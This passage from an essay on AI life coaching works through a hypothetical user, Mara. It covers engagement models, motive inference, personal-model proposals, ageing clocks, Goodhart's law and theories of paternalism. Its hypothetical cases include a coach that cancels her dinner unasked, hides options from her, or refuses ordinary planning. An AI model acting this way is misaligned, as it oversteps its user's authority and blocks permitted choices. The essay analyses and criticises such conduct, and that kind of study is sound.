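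Their model applies this to someone going through a stream of posts or videos. The user has two parts. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues count its valuation as the user's own. Four numbers describe the situation:

- $\bar{v}$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of what the user could be doing instead, which for Mara is sleeping.
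- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants to go on.
- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next one whatever system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user gets through $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar{v} - W$ from each. After that she may be stuck, because system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going. This phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each costs her $W$. The expected session length $T$ and the expected value $S$ to the user are therefore

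$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and it stays away if $E[S]$ would be negative.

Suppose $\bar{v} = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, and the company changes its content so that people want more of it, without making it any better.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Value to the user |
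|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

As $p$ goes from 0 to 0.75, sessions get 60% longer and the user loses 60% of the value. At 0.9, a session would last 14 items and leave her 4 units worse off than if she had never opened the app, so she stops using it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". A company that tracks only session length would see a run of apparent improvements and then lose her without warning. They also prove that, when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest at the setting where the user gets no net value.

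Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. If the company keeps $p$ at 0 and makes the content interesting for longer, raising $q$ to 0.875, sessions again last 8 items, but they are now worth 8 to the user instead of 2. Moreishness isn't always bad either, since gripping content is often better content. If $\bar{v}$ rises to 2.4 as $p$ rises to 0.5, the user gains 6 from a session, up from the original 5.

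Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the company wants its users to be happy. The harm comes from what the company measures, so good intentions don't prevent it. They point out that a browser plug-in working only for the user would have the same problem if it could see only her activity. An AI coach that rearranged Mara's feed based on her clicks would have this problem too, even if its developers sincerely wanted her to sleep.

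The model is theoretical rather than a measurement of real users, and it assumes that system 2 represents what the person really wants. That assumption is reasonable for potato chips but less obviously so for Mara, whose late scrolling may be the one unplanned hour in her day, and whose forward-looking side may be mostly worry about the partnership. Someone who made that assumption about system 1 instead could use the same equations and reach the opposite conclusion.

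### Inferring motives from a screen

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, use language models to infer people's motives from their behaviour. Their system takes screenshots as a person types and clicks, and one model turns these into written observations. A second model groups the observations and proposes a motive for each group. The same observation can belong to several groups. For example, juggling administrative tasks suggests a habit of overcommitting if the person has also volunteered for extra duties in the lab, and "productive procrastination" if she has left a lot of urgent work unfinished. The model first does this for each day and then groups the daily results, to distinguish patterns that last several days from passing moods. They call the resulting web a lattice.

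One participant checked Instagram likes, competitive coding rankings and his peers' salaries. He knew he did all three but had never linked them. The system connected them and inferred that he judged himself largely by external measures.

In a first evaluation, nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves from −3 to +3. Some statements came from the lattice and others from an earlier system that mainly reports facts and habits. Participants rated how far each statement revealed something important about who they were, and the lattice's statements averaged 1.17, compared with −0.37 for the earlier system's. For accuracy, the lattice's statements averaged 1.30 and the earlier system's 1.72, a difference that could be due to chance.

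Twelve other people then tested Dawn, an AI agent that uses these inferred motives to decide what help to offer. When a student had to write a project report, an ordinary agent proposed an outline. Dawn had inferred that she switched to social media when work felt uncertain, so it proposed splitting the report into small tasks with planned breaks. Participants rated 140 proposals on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's scored 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for an agent that had only the details of the task. Both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

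These results are encouraging, but they come from small groups of people who already used language models often. The accuracy ratings also have the same weakness as Wilberg's scores, because participants could only report what felt true. Several valued the system for telling them things they hadn't realised, and one thought a therapist would have needed several sessions to do the same.

The system told one participant that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He briefly wondered whether his life was "in disarray", then accepted that there was a tension but rejected the suggestion that it was bad for him. His evenings were equally consistent with a healthy social life and with a problem, and the system assumed they were a problem. Its instructions may have encouraged this by telling the model to look for conflicting observations. Another participant found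 that several of the system's statements were skewed because it had watched her only during spring break. A third called some of the statements "dramatized".

Zhao and colleagues see a risk of paternalism because language models tend to present subjective judgements in an authoritative tone, and users may not notice that they are subjective. But a system with no view about which habits are worth changing would only reinforce whatever the person already does. They suggest letting users edit Dawn's proposals, or start with their own idea for the system to refine.

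Zhao and colleagues also worry that people may be uncomfortable being "perceived" by an AI. Even a correct inference can be unwelcome, especially if it is critical, so they want future systems to model when to share an observation. Mara might accept "you put off sleep when you're worried about work" from her coach on a Sunday afternoon but hate it at one in the morning. Her screenshots would also be valuable to anyone who wanted to watch or persuade her, so Zhao and colleagues insist that users give explicit consent and control what the system collects.

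### A model of one user

A more radical idea is to train a language model to be like the user. The writer Gwern Branwen proposes this in *Guardian Angels* (2026), which comes close to a technical plan for the twin in Kelly's essay. A guardian angel would emulate one person's personality, values and preferences, and would write, plan and screen messages on her behalf.

Branwen's argument is based on the principal-agent problem. When one person (the principal) gets another (the agent) to act for her, the agent usually has its own interests. An estate agent, for example, may prefer a quick sale to a good price. Branwen thinks this problem is severe in commercial chatbots, because they serve companies that profit from subscriptions, advertising and eventually replacing the user. Making the agent as close a copy of the principal as possible leaves less room for their interests to differ. Branwen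 claims only that this "weakly solves" the problem, and says it leaves the alignment of AI in general unsolved.

The model would train continually on the person's emails, chats and notes, and on every correction she makes. Ordinary chatbots can store facts about a user, but correcting them doesn't change the underlying model. A guardian angel would also ask questions when unsure, and it might detect its own uncertainty by comparing the answers of several slightly different copies. It would ask many questions at first and eventually a few hard ones a day. Branwen trusts questions more than constant recording, because daily life is repetitive and there is soon nothing new to learn about a person from recording it. For example, few of Mara's ordinary evenings would show whether she'd give up the partnership for a friend.

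Branwen holds that a person should trust a model that captured all her values and preferences as much as she trusts herself, but Mara doesn't trust herself very much at midnight. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Guardian Angels* feared that copying values and personality would lead to "sycophancy hell", since most people have blind spots that a copy would share. *PersonalLLM* (2024), which introduces a dataset for studying personalised language models, includes a similar warning that tailoring answers to a user's past preferences may reinforce her political beliefs and biases. Another LessWrong commenter asked what a guardian angel should do for someone addicted to sports betting. It could find her better odds or help her stop, and both would serve something she wants.

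Branwen partly answers this with the principle of self-actualisation, under which a guardian angel should help its user develop her ideals and character rather than settle for an average of her present habits. But another principle of the proposal is that the angel must not guide her in any way that doesn't derive from her. A user like the betting addict has some wishes that express her ideals and others that are faults, and the two principles are compatible only if the system can tell which are which.

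Pure imitation would avoid this difficulty, because a model needs no theory of Mara's goals to predict from her past behaviour that she will scroll on two nights out of three. But Branwen wants the guardian angel to produce what its user would produce, "but with higher quality", and a third commenter objected that this phrase hides nearly all of the alignment problem. To improve on Mara, the model has to separate her aims from her mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this can't be done from behaviour alone.

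Asking Mara is the best available remedy, and Branwen's design relies heavily on it. How well it works is still unknown, because in mid-2026 Branwen was only starting on a prototype, trained on about a gigabyte of personal writing. Her answers may also conflict. A fourth commenter imagined a guardian angel that cuts off its user's internet at 8 p.m. because it predicts she would have done so herself. Mara might well approve of this in the morning and override it at midnight, and the developers would have to decide which answer to train on.

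## Longevity and the replacement of a goal by a score

Mara has clearly stated her first goal, to live to 95, so her coach doesn't have to infer it from her phone. But the result is decades away, and until then the coach has to work towards proxies such as her resting heart rate, the sleep score on her watch and her "biological age".

These proxies vary in quality. People with a fast resting heart rate tend to die earlier, as do people who sleep for very short or very long periods. A sleep score combines several measurements using the manufacturer's own formula, so its connection with lifespan is harder to judge. Biological age is the closest proxy for longevity, and there is now a lot of research on it.

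### How well ageing clocks predict death

An ageing clock is a formula that estimates biological age, usually from a blood sample. Most are epigenetic clocks, which use DNA methylation, a pattern of small chemical tags on DNA that changes over a lifetime. Developers fitted the first clocks to people's calendar age. This limits their use to a coach, because a perfect clock of that kind would only give Mara's calendar age. Developers fitted later clocks to deaths, as with GrimAge, or to how fast people's bodies decline, as with DunedinPACE. *LinAge2* compares several clocks and found that those trained on survival and bodily function predict death better than those trained on calendar age.

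Epigenetic clocks predict mortality, but only modestly. *Telomere Length, Epigenetic Age Acceleration, and Mortality Risk in US Adult Populations* cites a meta-analysis of 23 articles in which five extra years of epigenetic age was associated with an 8–15% higher risk of death. By comparison, five extra years of calendar age raises the risk by about half, since adult death rates double roughly every eight years. *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort* followed 699 adults for up to 24 years and found that those whose epigenetic age rose faster on several clocks were more likely to die, whatever their epigenetic age at the start.

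However, the clocks often give conflicting results. *Epigenetic clocks* (2026), an editorial in the journal eBioMedicine, cites a comparison of 14 clocks across 174 disease outcomes in which no clock performed best overall. It also notes that most clocks rest on correlations, so it's unclear whether the chemical changes cause decline or only accompany it. If they only accompany it, a coach could improve a person's score without improving their health.

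### Whether a regimen can move them

A coach needs a proxy for longevity that responds when someone does something that lengthens life. Blood pressure meets this requirement, because trials have shown that drugs that lower it prevent strokes and deaths. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far of how ageing clocks respond to interventions. It calculated the same 16 clocks for 51 studies of diets, exercise, drugs, supplements and medical procedures, using blood samples taken before and after each intervention.

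Taken together, the 16 clocks showed that 19 of the interventions lowered epigenetic age and five raised it. After correcting for the number of tests, which guards against chance results, these figures fell to 13 and three. Drugs had the largest effects, and lifestyle changes had smaller ones. Some results were consistent, such as those for two Mediterranean diets in healthy people, but most of the strong responses came from people who were ill. After the correction, no single clock showed a significant fall across the 41 studies of healthy people. Mara is healthy, so the evidence is weakest for users like her.

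Giving up smoking is one of the surest ways to live longer, yet only one of the newer, more reliable ageing clocks fell significantly when people quit. A more detailed analysis found an improvement in a score for the lungs, but a coach that ranked advice by its effect on a general ageing clock could still put quitting smoking below taking a supplement. Sehgal and colleagues hope that some clocks will eventually replace long trials, but they say it is still unclear whether short-term changes in a clock lead to longer or healthier lives.

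A single good result can also be a fluke. *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* (Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three small studies, of 14 to 30 people, in which one clock had shown a fall in biological age. One of the studies tested eight weeks of diet, exercise and supplements. None of the 11 clocks it added showed a significant fall in any of the three studies. But at least four of 12 clocks rose after major surgery, cancer treatment or COVID-19, so several clocks can rise together when something large happens to the body. The same Yale group led both papers and developed some of the clocks it recommends, but its warning applies to anyone selling a "younger" result from one test.

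### Goodhart's law

Another problem with choosing a regimen by its score is that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. This observation is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Part of the reason is statistical.

Suppose Mara's coach compares many regimens and recommends the one with the largest measured gain, in months of life. Each measured gain $M$ is the true gain $T$ plus an error $E$:

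$$M = T + E.$$

Assume that $T$ and $E$ are independent, follow bell curves centred on zero and have the same variance, $\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_E^2$. Most regimens then do little, and an error is as likely to flatter a regimen as to do the opposite. But the one that comes top probably got there partly by luck. If its measured gain is 10, the expected true gain is

$$E[T \mid M = 10] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2} \times 10 = 5.$$

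The coach reports a gain of ten months, but Mara can expect five. Picking the regimen with the best score is still sensible here, because five months is a gain. The harm is that she may put up with burdens that would be worth it for ten months but not for five.

If the coach averages four independent measurements of each regimen, the error variance falls to a quarter, and a measured gain of 10 now implies an expected true gain of 8. Repeating the test matters for ageing clocks because, as Borrus and colleagues note, retesting the same person can change the result by 0.9 to 2.4 years on the older clocks. Newer versions reduce this to 0.3 to 0.8 years. Repetition doesn't remove errors peculiar to one clock, which is a reason to check several.

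Retesting does not help if a regimen improves the number without improving health. Beta-blockers, for example, slow the heart without making a healthy person fitter. A coach whose only objective was a low resting heart rate would rate them highly for Mara, and the harder it pursued that objective, the worse a guide her heart rate would be to her health. She could end up worse off than if she had done nothing, whereas in the statistical case she gets less benefit than the coach promised.

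### When the person starts to want the score

Goodhart's law applies even if Mara remembers that the score is only a stand-in. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), describes a change in what people care about. A relative of Nguyen's went on a European holiday with two friends who owned Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always there, and nothing comparable measured art or friendship.

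Nguyen defines value capture as what happens when a person has rich or still-developing values, finds a simplified version of them in her surroundings, often a number, and lets it dominate her decisions without adapting it to her own life. She may do so willingly. The simplified version gives clear feedback and motivates people, and someone who would otherwise be inactive may be better off with it. But a person whose values are captured gives up the work of fitting them to her own personality and circumstances.

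Value capture is a separate problem from measurement error. John and Shelley would have missed the opera even if their wristbands had counted every step perfectly. Mara could care only about her health, not her score, and still be misled by a noisy blood test. Better clocks would help her, but they might make value capture more likely, because it's easier for people to live by a number they have good reason to trust.

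Nguyen doesn't object to using a number as a tool. A person who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy can aim at a step count for a few months, then ask whether she feels any better and drop the target if she doesn't. An AI coach could schedule this review. But the review may miss what Nguyen calls application capture, in which someone still describes her values the same way but judges her success by the metric. Mara might sincerely say she wants to be healthy and enjoy her life, yet count every day with a sleep score under 80 as a failure. To notice this, her coach would have to ask what made last week a good one, as well as what her goals are.

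An AI coach can also replace a goal with a score before the user does. *Full-Stack Alignment*, published in December 2025, gives the example of someone who tells an assistant that she is interested in "healthy living". The assistant could treat this as an instruction to improve her biomarkers, which are measurable signs of the body's condition, or it could find out what she cares about, which may be vitality and joy in moving about. With the first approach, a coach might send Mara to a treadmill because it raises her fitness score fastest. With the second, it might send her to the tennis club she misses. The paper warns that without the second approach, users may drift towards thin goals that are easy to optimise. It proposes this approach but lists as an open question whether values elicited in this way can reliably guide an AI agent.

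### What measuring does to people

Experiments support part of Nguyen's worry. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Etkin (2016) randomly assigned students to do something pleasant with or without a running count of how much they had done. The count made them do more but enjoy it less.

| Activity | Students | Amount done, without and with the count | Enjoyment out of 7, without and with |
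|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring shapes for 10 minutes | 105 | 6.9 and 8.7 shapes | 5.13 and 4.63 |
| Walking for a day, pedometer offered | 95 | More steps with the count | 5.33 and 4.82 |
| Walking for a day, pedometer given | 100 | More steps with the count | 5.21 and 4.47 |
| Reading for 8 minutes | 310 | 13.4 and 16.1 pages | 5.97 and 5.19 |

All but four of the students offered a pedometer accepted it, so people who chose to be measured also enjoyed the activity less. In the other walking experiment, students who could see their steps were also less happy and satisfied at the end of the day. Etkin attributes the effect to a change in how the activity feels, because students with a count were more likely to regard walking or reading as work. In two further experiments, students who had seen a count did less of the activity, or were less likely to continue, once the count was removed.

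The participants were students doing something for minutes or a day, and a few of the differences were of borderline statistical significance. Counting reduced enjoyment of reading among students who were given no instructions about why people read, but not among those whose instructions presented reading as useful. Much of what a longevity coach recommends is also done because it is useful. Mara doesn't take her blood pressure for fun, so counting can hardly reduce her enjoyment of it. But counting could spoil her Sunday walk with her sister, so a careful coach would leave it uncounted.

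Over longer periods and with more varied people, the average effect of self-tracking looks slightly positive. Jain, Pradhan and colleagues, in *Self-quantification and consumer well-being*, combined 88 studies with 42,102 participants and found a correlation of 0.15 between tracking and well-being. Tracking therefore accounts for about 2% of the differences in well-being between people, and results varied enormously between studies. People who tracked themselves also tended to worry more about their bodies and have lower self-esteem, which offset much of the benefit. Results were less favourable for students than for other people, which is a reason not to generalise too far from Etkin's experiments. However, many of the studies were surveys, and people who feel well may be more inclined to track themselves.

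Sleep is especially difficult to optimise because trying hard to fall asleep keeps people awake. Clinicians use the word "orthosomnia" for a preoccupation with perfect sleep, often involving a tracker. *Orthosomnia* (Pham, 2026) describes how monitoring and effort can make users anxious about ordinary night-to-night variation. Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on the definition. *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* classified between 3% and 14% of 523 people as cases, according to how much worry about sleep the criteria required. The criteria also included owning a tracker and having symptoms of insomnia, so the results don't show that trackers caused the worry.

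Most sleep-tracker users don't report harm. In a survey of 1,200 Canadians by Dion, Porteous and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, 231 had used a tracker, of whom nearly 45% felt it had improved their sleep and 4.5% noted a negative effect. Users slept about an hour less than other people, and the link between anxiety and short sleep was stronger among users. This may mean that trackers make anxious people sleep worse, or that anxious people who sleep badly buy trackers. In a small experiment, reported in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) gave 54 healthy sleepers a made-up good or poor score. The poor score didn't affect how alert their minds were before bed or how well they said they slept. People who already worry about sleep might react differently.

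The most encouraging trial combined sleep tracking with help in understanding the data. In *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, Spina, Andrillon and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 113 people with insomnia symptoms to two groups for five weeks. One group saw their data from a wristband and, in many cases, a headband. In a session with a trainee psychologist and in weekly reports, they also learned why the data might differ from their own impressions. The other group wore the devices without seeing the sleep data and had a session on good sleep habits. Afterwards, the first group's insomnia was milder by about half a standard deviation, and the two groups were equally anxious. The trial can't separate the effect of the data from that of the explanation, but an AI coach could supply both. Mara would probably be better off hearing that her watch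 and her memory often disagree, and that one bad night means little, than seeing only a score of 62.

### What the extra years are for

Suppose Mara's coach recommends an hour a day of regimen for the next 40 years. That comes to

$$1 \times 365 \times 40 = 14{,}600 \text{ hours},$$

or about 2.5 years of waking life at 16 hours a day. If she gets nothing else out of those hours, the regimen has to add at least 2.5 years to her life before she breaks even on time, and she gives up hours in her forties to get them back in her nineties.

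The calculation changes if Mara enjoys the hour, or if it makes her fitter and more cheerful in the meantime. An hour of tennis with friends, for example, is already part of a good life. Most people also care more about how many healthy years they have than about how long they live. Congdon's *The Ethics of Extending Life* cites a survey of 1,000 Americans in which nearly 80% wanted to live to 120, but only if they stayed mentally and physically healthy. A regimen that kept Mara vigorous in old age might suit her very well even if it added no years.

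An objective that contains only lifespan leaves all of this out. Another 20 minutes a day of some routine would take up about 300 waking days over 40 years, and a coach maximising Mara's expected lifespan would recommend it even if it added only one day to her life. The early steps, such as treating high blood pressure or taking up regular exercise, are likely to add far more time than they take. Later steps add less and less, but a coach that considers only lifespan has no reason to stop recommending them. Mara needs to decide what she wants to be alive for, and her coach needs to count the time its recommendations take away from those things.

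The American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson has gone further than almost anyone in handing over such decisions. He made his fortune from the payments company Braintree and has reportedly spent about $2 million a year on a programme called Blueprint. A medical team measures his body in detail, and what he calls an algorithm, based on those measurements and published research, sets his meals, sleep and exercise. He has said that the algorithm takes better care of him than he can. He blames his earlier poor health partly on "Evening Bryan", his name for himself at night, when he overate despite what he had resolved that morning. He therefore stopped letting himself make decisions about food in the evening.

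This is a reasonable way to deal with weak self-control. It resembles Mara locking her phone in a box, and Johnson chose it himself. But Johnson and his doctors also chose the goal and which measurements count, so he has handed over much less of the decision to the algorithm than his account suggests. His published results are mostly biomarkers from one man doing dozens of things at once, so they can't show which part works or whether he will live longer. Because he keeps what improves his numbers, his true gains are probably smaller than his measured ones.

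It's harder to say whether Johnson is a case of value capture. In 2024 he announced that he had stopped taking rapamycin, a drug he had used for years in the hope of slowing ageing. He cited side effects and a preprint in which the drug appeared to speed up ageing, as measured by a set of epigenetic clocks. Nguyen recommends this kind of revision, but Johnson has revised only his means. His goal is still the one in his slogan, "Don't Die". Someone who sincerely values staying alive above nearly everything else may lose little by spending his days on it. But if Mara lived like Johnson, she would probably have to skip most of the things that make her want to reach 95.

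### Who gets the benefit

Longevity coaching is easiest to defend when the advice is ordinary. Exercising, not smoking, and controlling blood pressure and blood sugar prevent a great deal of disease, but many people know this and still don't manage it. A coach that helped Mara do these things would be useful even if every ageing clock were worthless. It could also save her money by steering her away from doubtful treatments. CBS News' *Selling a longer, healthier life* describes a 2026 biohacking expo in New York where sellers promoted ozone, hydrogen and vibration therapies, and reports the cardiologist Eric Topol's warning that buyers should beware.

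Much of longevity medicine is out of reach for poorer people. Congdon cites a 2016 paper that found a gap of 14.6 years in life expectancy between the richest and poorest 1% of American men by income, and ten years among women. Longevity clinics mostly charge patients directly, and the benefits of preventive care build up over decades, so unequal access now could widen the gap later. Jordan Weiss, a researcher on ageing whom Congdon interviewed, notes that free treatment wouldn't be enough, because people also need to make sense of their results. Wealthy patients pay somebody to interpret theirs.

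Cheap AI coaches could narrow that part of the gap. A chatbot that explains a cholesterol result and suggests what to ask the doctor does some of the work Weiss describes for people who have nobody else to ask, but it may not reach them. In Dion and colleagues' survey, sleep trackers, which supply a coach with data, were more common among people with higher incomes and better health cover, so Mara is a more typical early user than the person who cleans her firm's offices.

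Thrive AI Health, a coaching company announced by OpenAI's Sam Altman and the wellness entrepreneur Arianna Huffington, planned to improve people's sleep, food, movement, stress and social contact through personalised prompts. In *Why an ‘AI health coach’ won’t solve the world’s chronic disease problems*, the sociologist Jathan Sadowski (2024) argues that this plan treats illness as the result of individual choices, when income, free time and access to good food and medical care can matter far more. For example, a reminder to stretch in the sunshine does little for someone working a 12-hour shift.

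Some of Sadowski's doubts concerned the reliability of AI models in 2024, but the argument about social causes doesn't depend on how good the models are. It also doesn't show that coaching is useless to an individual, since Mara can go to bed earlier even though she can't quickly change her country's housing or health policy. The objection is much stronger against governments or employers that offer coaching in place of shorter hours or better care. It also applies to the coach's advice. If Mara's working hours ruin her sleep, a coach that only adjusts her bedtime routine misses the main cause, and she might do better with help asking for shorter hours.

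## Paternalism

An AI coach acts paternalistically when it interferes with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Suppose Mara's coach predicts that dinner with two friends will make her lose an hour and a half of sleep before an important meeting, so it cancels the reservation and sends her friends an apology. Many people would object that this is paternalistic, even if the prediction is correct and Mara had asked the coach to help her sleep better.

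### Can software be paternalistic?

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or failing to do, Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy,
2. X acts without Y's consent, and
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

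*Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps* (Kühler, 2021) concludes that AI health apps can be paternalistic if we loosen this definition slightly.

Interference is the easiest condition for an app to meet. An app can't physically restrain anyone, but it can control things that restrict people, such as a car that won't start when the driver is too tired. A coach that can edit Mara's calendar and bookings already has this kind of power. An app can also influence people's decisions by making some options enticing and leaving others out. Kühler imagines one that detects a food intolerance its user doesn't know about and drops the problem ingredients from its recipes without telling her. Users who trust the app have little reason to look for what is missing.

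It is harder to judge whether Mara consented, because she installed the coach and connected her calendar. Kühler argues that agreeing to use an app doesn't mean agreeing to every influence it has, especially those a user doesn't know about. You might welcome a friend's unprompted suggestions about your life and still object if he hid a good option because he thought it wouldn't benefit you. Kühler's argument seems right, so a line in the terms of service can't settle whether Mara consented to losing the dinner.

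The remaining condition concerns whose good the act is for. Kühler holds that software has no beliefs or intentions, so he replaces them with goal-directed behaviour and a measurable target that works as if it were an idea of the user's good. He argues that the software can be paternalistic even though the developers chose the target. He compares the developers to parents who tell an older child to look after a younger one. The older child is interfering too, although the parents may be responsible.

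This condition also excludes some bad behaviour from paternalism. If the coach cancels dinner because its developer earns more when Mara spends the evening in the app, it is exploiting her rather than acting paternalistically, and no argument about her welfare can excuse it. Mixed motives are harder to classify, for example if the company also sells a sleep programme that would do her good.

### Means, ends and two meanings of "soft"

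Paternalism about means (weak paternalism) overrides how a person pursues a goal, while paternalism about ends (strong paternalism) overrides the goal itself. Dworkin illustrates the difference with a man about to jump out of a window. If he expects to float to the ground, a paternalist about means may stop him because he is wrong about a fact. If he is jumping because he thinks spontaneity is important, only a paternalist about ends may stop him.

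Cancelling Mara's dinner could be either kind of paternalism. If she cares most about being sharp for the meeting, the coach has overridden her choice of means. If she would rather see her friends and be tired, it has overridden her ends. Kühler argues that a health app can't tell these cases apart because health is its only goal. This applies less to a coach built on a language model, which can keep track of several goals and ask Mara which matters more tonight. But if it doesn't ask, it has to rank them itself, and so it decides her ends for her while appearing to help only with the means.

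"Soft paternalism" has two meanings that people often confuse. The philosopher Joel Feinberg uses it to mean interfering only when a choice isn't informed or voluntary. The standard example, from John Stuart Mill, is a person about to step onto a rotten bridge. If there is no time or shared language for a warning, a soft paternalist may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him go, while a hard paternalist may sometimes stop him anyway. By Feinberg's standard, Mara's coach could make sure she knows that tomorrow's meeting has moved to 7 a.m., but must then let her spend the evening as she chooses.

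It is hard to say how voluntary a choice must be for a soft paternalist to respect it. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* lists Feinberg's requirements, including knowing the relevant facts, being free of coercion, not being in a disturbed emotional state, and having thought the matter over. Few decisions fully meet all of these. A coach that treated tiredness as a failure of voluntariness could overrule Mara most evenings and still call itself a soft paternalist. Some people also like to be impulsive and don't want to be saved from every hasty decision. Some critics object that soft paternalism permits too little intervention, since it lets people ruin their lives as long as they do so knowingly.

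In its looser sense, "soft paternalism" means influencing people by gentle methods, especially nudges. A nudge presents options in a way that makes people more likely to choose a particular one, without removing any or making any much harder or more expensive to choose. For example, a school cafeteria can put fruit at eye level. Nudging someone whose choice is already informed and voluntary isn't soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense, whereas grabbing the stranger at the bridge is, even though it isn't gentle.

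Dworkin doubts that most nudges are paternalistic, because a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy. Hidden nudges are more troubling. In one experiment, office workers paid for their coffee more often when a picture of a pair of eyes hung above the machine, though most hadn't noticed it or hadn't connected it with paying. On a plausible test that Dworkin discusses, a nudge limits someone's autonomy if she would reject the influence once she knew about it, and it would then stop working. But in a study of end-of-life care, a default option remained just as effective when people knew someone had chosen it to influence them. Mara's coach could therefore tell her that it lists early restaurant tables first to protect her sleep.

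### Substituting one's judgement

Seana Shiffrin explains the wrong of paternalism differently, as an insulting distrust of another person's judgement. As Begon summarises the account, someone acts paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgement for another person's, assuming hers is better, about something that affects that person's interests or is properly theirs to control. Paternalism therefore doesn't have to restrict anyone. If you refuse to help a friend build shelves because you think he ought to learn carpentry and won't do it without a push, you treat him paternalistically, although he can still build whatever he likes.

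Hiding a smoker's cigarettes without permission is paternalistic and insulting even if he wants to quit, because it shows distrust of his willpower. Jonathan Quong, who defends a similar view, adds that assuming somebody lacks a piece of information needn't be insulting. An AI coach that tells Mara about the loan new partners have to take out is assuming only that nobody has mentioned it, whereas one that keeps the partnership application form from her is assuming that she can't be trusted with the decision.

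Shiffrin's account counts a conference participant as paternalistic if he interrupts a questioner because he thinks he can put her point better, and few philosophers share that intuition. The account also depends on motive, and a computer program presumably doesn't look down on anyone, but its developers can. If they write a rule that overrides users after 10 p.m. because they think people choose badly at night, the rule applies their judgement to Mara. The account is harder to apply to behaviour that a system learned in training without anyone intending it. Dworkin's definition is more helpful there, because we can at least ask how the system affected Mara's options.

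### Four cases

Cancelling the dinner was paternalistic under all of the definitions, but milder behaviour is paternalistic under only some of them. In each of these cases the coach is trying to protect Mara's sleep.

| What the coach does | On Dworkin's definition | On Shiffrin's account |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to plan an all-night work session | Probably not paternalistic, since she can plan it herself | Paternalistic if it refuses because she can't be trusted to choose |
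| Hides late restaurant tables | Paternalistic if she is entitled to know about them | Paternalistic unless she asked for this |
| Nags her to go to bed | Usually not paternalistic | Depends on whether it reasons with her or wears her down |
| Cancels dinner | Paternalistic | Paternalistic |

A refusal is paternalistic only if it is for Mara's sake. When the coach won't help her take credit for a colleague's work, it is protecting the colleague. Its refusal to plan her all-nighter is for her own sake, and Shiffrin's account explains why she might feel patronised. This refusal does little practical harm if she can easily plan the night herself, but it does more if she has come to depend on the coach for her planning.

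Hiding late restaurant tables from Mara is worse in one respect than refusing to book them, because she can't argue with a decision she doesn't know about. Whether hiding options is paternalistic depends on what she has asked for. Shiffrin holds that giving people options they have asked not to have can also be paternalistic, for instance if the giver thinks resisting temptation would be good for their character. If Mara had told the coach never to show her late-night takeaway menus and it showed them to strengthen her willpower, it would be overruling her just as much as if it hid the tables.

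Nagging is hard to classify as paternalism because it can consist entirely of good reasons. Shiffrin regards reasoned persuasion as respectful. George Tsai replies that it can be paternalistic if the persuader distrusts people to weigh the reasons properly and so offers them before people have had a chance to think for themselves. Timing and repetition therefore matter. Mara learns something from the first message saying that the meeting is at 7 a.m., but the fifth adds nothing new, so it can only work by wearing her down.

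For the cancelled dinner, London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a stricter test of when paternalism is justified. They describe two friends talking on an underground platform. One absent-mindedly boards a train going the wrong way, and the other drags him off. London and Heidari think this is justified because it meets four conditions:

- The friend knows what the passenger would choose if he were informed and had thought about it.
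- The passenger is unaware of a fact that would change his choice.
- There is no time to tell him.
- The burden on him is no greater than the risk of letting him go.

Mara's coach fails at least one of these conditions, because it could have sent her a message. It probably also fails the requirement to know what she would choose, because it has an estimate of her sleep but may not know that one of the friends has just lost her job. The coach would have a much better case if Mara were on a delayed flight without internet, certain to miss the dinner and about to be charged a no-show fee.

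The definition of an AI assistant in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* leads to a similar result because it requires the assistant to act in line with the user's expectations. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou restate this to mean that users must recognise the assistant's action as something they would or could have done themselves. Mara might recognise cancelling a dinner from the airport as her own sort of decision, but probably not standing up a friend in trouble to get more sleep.

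### When a health app decides what health is

Kühler allows that some paternalism by health apps could be acceptable, but raises several problems that developers would have to deal with. One is that the developers define the good the app is designed to promote, and the app can't defend their choice in an argument.

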